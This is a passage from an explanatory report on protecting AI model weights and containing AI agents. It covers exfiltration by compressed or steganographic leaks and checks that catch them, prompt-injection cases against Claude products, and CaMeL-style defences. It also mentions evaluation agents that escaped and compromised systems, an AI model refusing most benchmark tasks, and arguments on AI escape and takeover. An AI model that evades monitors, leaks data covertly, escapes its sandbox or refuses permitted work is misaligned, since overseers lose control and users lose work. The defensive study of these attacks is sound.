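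Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict egress, the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the control "unique, experimental" and describes it as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

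The control combined a structural cap, which would slow a thief down, with other systems that detected and blocked unusual use of bandwidth. Anthropic did not say what its limits were, but expected them to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed. A side benefit of setting the limits was that the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

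Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its safeguards, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The report does describe a separate control on requests for temporary access. An employee needs a physical security key, a justification and a second person's approval, and the access then expires.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, goes much further. It sets out what an AI company would need to reach Level 5. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing, but notes that this does not imply endorsement. The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth should prevent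 theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". Anything too large for the limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media.

That rule would hamper developers who want to train one model across several data centres, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may prove infeasible under the limit. They suggest, speculatively, that sites could exchange updates once a day by physically moving storage devices. The design seems more practical for a company that uses its best model internally, to automate its own research, than for one that serves it to millions of customers. The draft describes misaligned AI models as a form of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to them.

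### Compression and many small leaks

A thief can steal a compressed copy of the weights instead of an exact one. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights more, accept a badly damaged copy, and repair it later with further training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They split its weights into groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook, then compressed the remaining error in the same way. This reduced the model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14, which they round up to 16. They then trained the compressed copy on a billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01% of the original training data. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same training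 did no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

The paper's upper figure of 100-fold compression is less certain. It is based on a larger model, Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed to about a tenth of a bit each. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the compressed model still works.

To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customer accounts. If compression makes a model of size M smaller by a factor of c, the theft takes

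T = M ÷ (c × E × N × s) days,

where E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data that can carry hidden material. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

Suppose that the model is one terabyte and the attacker has 10,000 accounts. Each receives a megabyte a day, mostly as images, and a tenth of that can carry hidden data. The accounts together then receive one gigabyte of stolen data a day. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the results are:

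| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 16-fold | 62.5 | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 90% |

A cap that looks extremely safe for the full file may therefore be close to useless for a compressed one. A cautious designer would divide the file size by 100 before calculating how long it would take to copy out. At one kilobyte per second, that reduces the time from 32 years to 116 days.

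Splitting the theft among servers has a similar effect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each server's share is 100 megabytes. If each server is capped at one kilobyte per second, the whole model can leave in about 28 hours, or in less than two hours with 16-fold compression, without any server exceeding its limit. The cap therefore has to apply to the total leaving the site, and to every site that holds a copy.

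### Checking answers for hidden data

A company that cannot lower its cap further without cutting off customers can try to reduce how much stolen data fits under the cap. Rinberg and colleagues proposed doing this by checking whether the model would have produced each answer.

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using a random number. Suppose the model has written "The weather is" and gives "fine" a probability of 50%, "mild" 30% and "dull" 20%. In one common method, a random number below 0.5 selects "fine", a number from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "mild", and a higher one selects "dull". A compromised server could ignore the random number and choose "fine" to encode a 0 or "mild" to encode a 1. Customers would see nothing odd, since either word makes sense.

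But the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. If the seed gives 0.62, an honest server must choose "mild". The checking system works as follows:

1. A separate machine records each question, the answer, the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of these records and recalculates which tokens the model should have chosen. It already has the full answer, so it can check every position in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing the answer did.
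3. If an answer differs from the recalculation by more than a set amount, the security team investigates. The company could also hold answers back until they pass.

The recalculation never matches perfectly, because computers round numbers and the order in which a processor adds them can change the last digits. If the random number were 0.500001, two machines working correctly might choose different words. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties, where a mismatch would look like a rounding difference. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were this uncertain, usually between two options. A choice between two options carries one bit, so the attacker can leak roughly 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the attacker could choose any token in the vocabulary.

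Rinberg and colleagues estimated that on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model they tested, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel without producing tokens the system would class as dangerous. At that rate, if the company sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. This comparison overstates the defence's benefit, because the one-day figure assumes that stolen data could replace all of the traffic, and customers would presumably complain.

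The guarantee holds only if the verification server is uncompromised and the records are complete and never altered afterwards. The attacker must also be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. Data must have no other way out, such as a covert channel in the timing of the answers. Most of these conditions require other controls, including an append-only log.

The method detects a server whose output departs from what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues point out in a footnote that it offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. This limitation matters particularly if the insider is the AI model itself. If an agent read a secret file and encoded it in its choice of words, the verification server would run the same model on the same input, get the same words and find nothing wrong.

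### False alarms and patient attackers

Rinberg and colleagues give the rate at which honest tokens look dangerous as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If errors are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.01%, and a 99% chance at 1%. The paper leaves each company to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

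A successor paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026), addresses this by judging whole answers and accumulating the evidence over time. The method is like betting repeatedly that the server is leaking weights, at odds that are at best fair if it isn't.

Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding. The gambler starts with £1. After each answer with such a mismatch, the money is multiplied by 5.5, and after each answer without one it is halved. With an honest server, the average multiplier is at most

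0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the gambler should not expect to profit. A gambler who starts with £1 and only ever makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200, however long the game lasts. The alarm goes off at £200. If every answer contained a suspicious mismatch, four would be enough, since 5.5<sup>4</sup> is about 915. (The real system adjusts its bets as it learns, so it starts more slowly.) Allowing another 0.5% for a mistaken estimate of the honest rate, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that the traffic and equipment stay as they were during calibration.

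Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using simulated sequences of 250 answers. It caught every attacker who could not see the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. They also tested the earlier classification with an alarm at the first dangerous token. It flagged nearly every honest sequence and caught none of these attackers.

Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could stick to near-ties. On the model Qwen3-32B, the new method always caught an attacker leaking 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one leaking 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest answers contained more mismatches for the attacker to hide among.

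If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, and each token leaks 0.03 bits, a one-terabyte model would take almost three years to leak, or about 66 days if its weights were compressed 16-fold. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, acknowledge that their method does not prevent the theft of small secrets, and that a company can monitor and limit the channel but cannot close it, since the server has to answer its customers.

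### When the secret is small

Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a storage service. The attacker then has to get just the decryption key past the cap, and that key may be 32 bytes long. The cap on the main servers therefore protects the weights only if every other copy, encrypted or not, has comparable protection.

An insider may also be able to steal the method for making the weights instead of the weights themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these are scattered across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and a brief conversation can convey some of them. A bandwidth limit is poorly suited to protecting such information, because a ten-page description would take only 30 seconds to send under a cap of one kilobyte per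 second, and someone could also read it off a screen. RAND thinks companies can still reduce the risk substantially with practical steps.

The thief would still need the computing power to train a model, which would deter a criminal gang more than a rival state. Even so, the insider's skill matters most in this kind of theft, because a very capable insider could pick out the few kilobytes that a competitor lacks, while a mediocre one may have to copy everything and let somebody else work out what is valuable. Unlike the size of the weights, the amount of data an insider needs to take depends partly on what the insider and the recipient can work out for themselves.

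Harm that does not involve theft may need even less data. A command to delete a database can be shorter than 30 characters, and a message that persuades an employee to open a door is not much longer. No cap that allows useful answers would stop either. A company could instead limit the number of commands, but a single command may be enough to cause harm.

### Using the time

Where the cap does work, it only delays the theft, so the security team has to stop the transfer before it finishes. At one megabyte per second, a thief needs 11.6 days to copy a terabyte. If the team takes two weeks to investigate an alarm without blocking the traffic, the thief can take the whole terabyte despite the cap. Barings also failed to act in the time it had. Its auditors warned it more than six months before it collapsed, but it left Leeson in charge of both the front and back offices.

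A very low cap could help even if nobody notices the leak. Rinberg and colleagues argue that weights stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has them all. This is plausible for a commercial rival, since newer models will have replaced the stolen one. The argument is weaker if the model could help someone build a weapon, because a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. The delay might also not stop an AI system from trying to copy itself.

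Limits on payments are simpler than caps on data because they limit the loss itself. If a clerk can transfer at most £10,000 a day and the company checks its accounts every five days, the clerk can steal at most £50,000 before the check. The clerk can't get around the limit by compressing the money or choosing the most valuable part of it, as an insider could with data. But separate limits on each account add up, as separate caps on each server do. A clerk with access to 100 accounts could take £1 million a day unless one limit covers them all.

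Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model's weights is worth far less than the whole. If so, a company that cuts the connection on day ten of an eleven-day theft may have lost very little, whereas a clerk who is stopped halfway through stealing money keeps half of it.

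## Claude's products and the problem of the permitted exit

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect a secret of a few dozen bytes, so companies that run AI agents also restrict where data may go, usually with an allowlist of network addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes how this and other limits have worked in three products based on Claude, the company's family of AI models.

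The post reports failures as well as designs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, welcomed the detail. He often complains that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the sandboxes (Willison, 2026). However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, a trade-press report, repeats them with the company as its source.

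### Asking permission or limiting ability

A company can limit the damage an agent does by having a person approve its actions, or by restricting what the agent can do regardless of approval. Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on a developer's own computer, began with approvals. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved those too, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each one, and this approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that approvals users click through may create an "illusion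 of oversight".

Anthropic then added a sandbox that relies on the computer's operating system. Inside it, Claude can read files and change those in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. These firm limits made most permission requests unnecessary, cutting their number by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Another option is to let an AI model do the approving. Claude Code has an automatic mode that catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If each overeager action independently has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does so is

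1 − 0.83<sup>5</sup> ≈ 61%.

Anthropic therefore recommends the automatic mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. Training the model to resist attacks has a similar limit. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. On one benchmark of such attacks, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for a single attempt, but 5% to 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

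### Three products with different boundaries

| Product | What Claude's code can reach | What enforces the limit | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | gVisor and the server infrastructure around it | Work on files on their own computer, and a workspace that lasts between sessions |
| Claude Code | Files on the developer's computer, with changes allowed only in the project folder | The computer's operating system | Freedom from interruptions, since some requests remain and they must understand them |
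| Claude Cowork | The folder the user chooses | A virtual machine | A quick start, and live security monitoring of Claude's activity |

In the chat product, claude.ai, Claude's code never runs on the user's machine. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems, and its customers from each other, which is a familiar problem for any company that runs other people's code.

Claude Code has a weaker boundary than the table suggests. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that program to run a command without the sandbox, so the trusted base includes the user's attention.

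Cowork is an agent for general office work, and Anthropic did not think it reasonable to expect Cowork's users to judge technical commands. Claude works inside a virtual machine that has access only to the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder. An administrator or user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. Two of the product's six main isolation mechanisms operate from outside the virtual machine, so they would still hold if Claude gained full administrator rights inside it. Claude could still damage whatever is in the folder.

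The user's passwords and keys stay in the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives only a temporary token with reduced powers, which Anthropic can cancel separately. As with Noyan's task-based permissions, Claude cannot leak the user's passwords and keys because it never receives them.

In Cowork's first version, the program that runs the agent and connects the model to its tools was inside the virtual machine, along with the code it ran. Nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the program outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could help the user fix a fault. It judged that this barely affected security, because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly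 because some had to work with other programs on the computer. Users and administrators now have to decide which of those tools to trust.

### A planted instruction that looked like work

In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, using an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt was routine set-up instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

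The 96% figure comes from a single prompt, so it is not a general success rate for such attacks, but the explanation applies more widely. Anthropic's safeguards in the model depend on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. There was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

The company concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them. Neither control depends on how anyone judges the request. The sandbox lets Claude read files by default, so somebody would presumably have to add a rule to hide the credentials.

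Discussing the attack created a further risk. Staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. The researchers added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork's allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's own service because the product needs that service to work. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that address to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but the proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, let the data through because the destination was on the allowlist.

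Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a grant of ability, because approving an address approves every function available there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but the address Claude needed for its ordinary work also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Similarly, a company that lets a clerk phone the bank also lets the clerk request anything the bank will do by phone.

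An allowlist can therefore permit much more than it appears to. If it names 20 services with 50 functions each, it grants 1,000 abilities, though the person who wrote it may have considered only the 20 names. Even a service with one obvious function can be a problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still get confidential data out in a plausible message.

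Anthropic responded by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own token, so Claude can no longer use an attacker's account. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

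The agents that escaped from OpenAI's cyber security evaluation in July 2026 then compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, argues that an agent's boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on its output. His team had studied seven sandbox escapes from popular coding tools, all of which involved trusted software outside the sandbox.

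### Custom parts and blind spots

Anthropic's own proxy failed, while the standard virtual machines and other long-established components in its products held. The company's start-up code had also failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a downloaded project could run an attacker's command as soon as the developer opened it. In Anderson's terms, a check existed but did not run on every access. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the folder's settings.

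Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components, because established ones have survived far more attacks. But developers can't always avoid custom components. A standard component can block all network access, but a rule such as "upload files only to this user's account" depends on how a particular product works. Somebody has to write the code that enforces that rule, and it is likely to be the newest and least tested code in the system.

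Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect signs of an intrusion. That software can detect that the virtual machine confining Claude is running, but not what happens inside it, so the security team cannot watch what Claude does there. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A theft through a permitted route appears in those logs only as a successful, authorised request.

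### Tracking where data came from

Such thefts require an agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, so one way to prevent them is never to give an agent all three. The Frontier Model Forum describes this rule and notes that it can make agents less useful. Under it, an email assistant could, for example, read every message but write only to approved recipients.

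A more flexible approach is to label data and check the labels whenever the agent acts, much as Bell and LaPadula's rules do for files. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a system, called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). It addresses the problem, explained by Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, that a language model receives the user's request and the emails or web pages it reads as a single stream of text. Nobody knows a reliable way to make the model obey instructions in one part and ignore them in another.

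Willison had proposed a partial solution in 2023 that divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Planted instructions cannot change which actions are chosen, but they can still corrupt the data those actions use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The privileged model plans the right steps, but text planted in the email makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

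CaMeL adds a check on the data:

1. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before either model has read the email. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not an AI model, carries out the steps. It labels each piece of data with its sources and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Since the address came from the email, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too.
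4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule, such as that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, it can refuse or ask the user.

The check is structural because it depends on the labels and not on whether anyone recognises the planted text. Labels could also have helped in the Cowork case. If the user's files had been labelled as readable only by the user, a rule could have blocked their upload to a stranger's account, even at an approved address. But somebody would have had to write that rule. As Willison notes, the CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing and maintaining rules takes work, and asking the user questions brings back approval fatigue.

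### The cost in lost tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, along with attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL originally completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later tests by other researchers found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks. None succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own, so 29 may be an underestimate. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports usefulness comparable to CaMeL's for a system that uses a programming language's rules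 to track data, without needing two separate models.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to check the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose an agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, a check made at each action may catch the omission only after the agent has done a long investigation. CaMeLoT works out every order in which the plan's steps could happen, rejects the plan at the start and gives the privileged model the sequence that would break the rule, so it can write a better plan.

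CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about what an agent must eventually do, such as close or hand over every incident ticket it opens. In a test by Nikolaou and colleagues, it caught all seven of the unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. However, they had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express.

They also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems completed the same 42 tasks, both blocked another 17, and both failed at 22 because the plan did not do what the user wanted. On each of the other 16, only one system succeeded. The test contained no attacks, so the 17 blocked tasks were all legitimate requests.

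### Passing work between agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but companies increasingly use several. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent coordinates two others, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator asked one for database records, correctly treated them as untrusted, and summarised them. It then included the summary in a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user, including text an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed confidential data to an outsider.

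Untrusted data had become trusted simply by passing from one agent to another. Anthropic warns of a similar risk in systems that trust their own agents' output more than raw tool results.

The remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool, and labels stay attached when data passes between agents. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% with no CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell:

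| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

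Stronger models generally lost less. Fable 5's scores are low mainly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 20.6 percentage points with no measured gain in security, since none of the 949 attacks had worked on the model without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against dropping CaMeL on this basis, because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of an attacker who adapts to the model. Every leading model tested against adaptive attackers has been vulnerable to some of their attacks.

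Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an agent opens a bill and finds that it must first register with the supplier, it cannot add that step unless the plan already allowed for it. These experiments used only fixed plans, with no rules about data, and in practice such rules would presumably block some tasks too.

### Agents that use a screen

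Fixed plans are harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

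Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete unprotected, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each. A similar system called Fides, which plans one step at a time while hiding tool results from the planner, achieved comparable results on another set of tasks. But Fides processed 29.6 times as much text as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

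An attacker cannot add an action to a fixed plan but may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead an agent to a malicious website, because the plan already included closing such notices. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for its opinion, but attacks got past both defences. Rules about data are also difficult to apply, because the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

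### Gaps in the tracking and a dishonest planner

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that tracking protects data only in the flows it covers, and it found cases that CaMeL's interpreter misses. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a confidential email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the change never runs, and the interpreter doesn't label the answer as depending on the email. Anyone who sees "no" still learns that the email doesn't mention a merger. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, although a better interpreter could close it.

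A larger limitation is that CaMeL assumes an honest planner. It was designed to protect an agent from other people's text and treats the user's request as trusted. In Anthropic's February exercise, the malicious step was in the user's request, so the privileged model would probably have included it in the plan. A rule about who may read the credentials could still have stopped the agent from sending them out.

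The privileged model could also be the insider. Nikolaou and colleagues treat any fixed text that the planner writes into its program as trusted. A planner with a hidden objective could therefore write in an address it chose, and a rule that requires a trusted recipient would allow the message. Rules about who may read each file would still apply, because the labels they rely on come from the data, not the planner. The planner never sees the contents of the files, so it would have to decide what to steal without reading any of it.

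## Which controls hold when the insider is more capable than the designers

CaMeL's planner cannot read a file that the system never shows it, however capable the planner is. But it might persuade the user to approve a suspicious message, and a more capable planner would be better at that. Most of the controls in the eight cases likewise provide some protection that the insider's skill does not affect and some that it affects a lot. Whether each part would hold against an insider more capable than the designers depends mainly on what its guarantee assumes.

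| Control | What it assumes | Does greater skill weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir's secret sharing; one-way links | The information or the physical path is absent | No |
| Credentials that the insider never receives | The authority is absent | Only if the insider can get equivalent access elsewhere |
| Allowlists of network addresses | The approved addresses offer no harmful functions | Yes, if the author overlooked a function |
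| Encryption and digital signatures | A mathematical problem is hard | Yes, possibly without warning |
| Kernels, virtual machines and other sandboxes | The implementation has no usable flaw | Yes, but less if the code is small and proved |
| Two approvals | The two parties are independent | Yes |
| Append-only logs | Nobody can break the hash function, and a reader understands the record | Hardly at all for altering entries; yes for disguising them |
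| Caps on outgoing data and payments | Someone reacts in time | Partly |

### Why the entries differ

Greater skill does not help an insider deduce a secret when the information available to the insider reveals nothing about it. For example, one share of a two-share secret is equally consistent with every possible secret, so an insider who has only that share cannot narrow down the possibilities. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale that grades sandbox strength from 0 to 4. Grade 2 is for limits that a program inside the sandbox cannot bypass but an operator could change. Grade 3 is for limits that the kernel enforces and nobody can undo once they apply. Grade 4 is for sandboxes that do not contain the protected resource.

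Withholding authority from the insider is almost as strong, but it is harder to be sure that the insider really lacks it. Willison (2026) describes a product that gives the agent's code a placeholder instead of a secret key. A proxy swaps in the real key when a request goes to an approved address. The agent cannot leak the key but can still use it for anything that address allows. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses an agent whose permissions specified which part of a booking system it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. A more capable agent will probably notice more of these gaps than the person who wrote the permissions did.

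The entry for mathematics became easier to defend in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of new findings that affect the security of some current cryptographic methods. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, these findings are unpublished and separate from the lattice results that Anthropic released two days earlier. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard for signatures and key exchange. For systems that nobody can fix immediately, the National Security Agency advises isolation and monitoring, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, so the agency falls back on removing the path when the mathematics is in doubt.

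A more capable insider is better at finding flaws in a sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees with Trail of Bits that ordinary virtual machines are no longer enough, and quotes its warning that even a feature as innocuous as a display adds something to attack. A small kernel with a proof of correctness is attractive because even a highly skilled insider can't find flaws that don't exist. But the proof covers only the code, and Spectre showed that processor flaws can go unnoticed for a long time.

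A skilled insider can weaken the independence of two approvers by picking requests that both are likely to misjudge, or by trying to influence both of them. If the second approver is a copy of the first, the two may not be independent even when the insider has no skill.

An append-only log depends on a hash function and a reader. None of the 2026 results described in earlier sections broke the kind of hash function these logs use, so the entries seem safe for now. The reader is the weaker part, because a more capable insider can more easily make a harmful action look routine.

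A cap on data limits a more capable insider to the same amount, but that insider may need to send less. They can also delay the response by giving an innocent explanation, as Leeson did. Caps on payments work better because an insider can't compress money the way they can compress data.

### The argument that no confinement would hold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that people should not count on confining a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Designers can block only the escape routes they know about. A far more capable system will probably find others, and it may need to succeed only once. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's summary, "sooner or later, it will out," and gives this argument as the main reason AI alignment researchers have traditionally doubted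 such approaches.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes a route that a designer missed. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts to maximise a numerical reward. He imagined that its creators would send the reward and so train the agent to behave as they wished. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that the agent could get an even higher reward by seizing the channel that carries it, because nothing in the design kept the channel out of the agent's reach.

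In *Option control*, Carlsmith examines the stronger claim that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, roughly enough power to take over. If this is true, every structure humans can design would eventually fail, and safety would depend on the second agent. People would then need some assurance that the two agents would not cooperate, which is the independence assumption again.

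In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They are disputing the fatalism of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which escape looks inevitable.

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the winning moves but can be confident of losing. However, if the grandmaster has only a king left, the beginner can't lose by checkmate, because the rules don't allow a lone king to deliver one. The beginner can know this without foreseeing any moves, and Shamir's scheme gives the same kind of assurance.

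Unlike chess players, the designers of a real system may not know all the rules. Before 2018, a designer could have been right that a program had no permission to read the kernel's memory but wrong to conclude that it could not learn the contents. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a particular building, cable or processor has no usable path than against the reasoning that an insider cannot use a path that does not exist. Designers can make unknown paths less likely by making systems smaller and removing connections, but they cannot rule out unknown physical effects that would create one.

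Carlsmith describes the ideal outcome as a system with no option that has a real chance of leading to a takeover. Preventing a takeover would then not depend on the system's motives, although people would still have to get useful work from it. This standard is lower than perfect confinement, because a system that leaks a few bits may still be unable to take over, depending on who receives them and what that person can do.

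### Persuading the people who hold the keys

Many boundaries have a person who can open them, and an insider may find it easier to persuade that person than to break the boundary. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky tested this with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. He played a superintelligence confined to a text conversation, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* reports that the "superintelligence" often won, which may have helped convince researchers at the time that confinement was a dead end.

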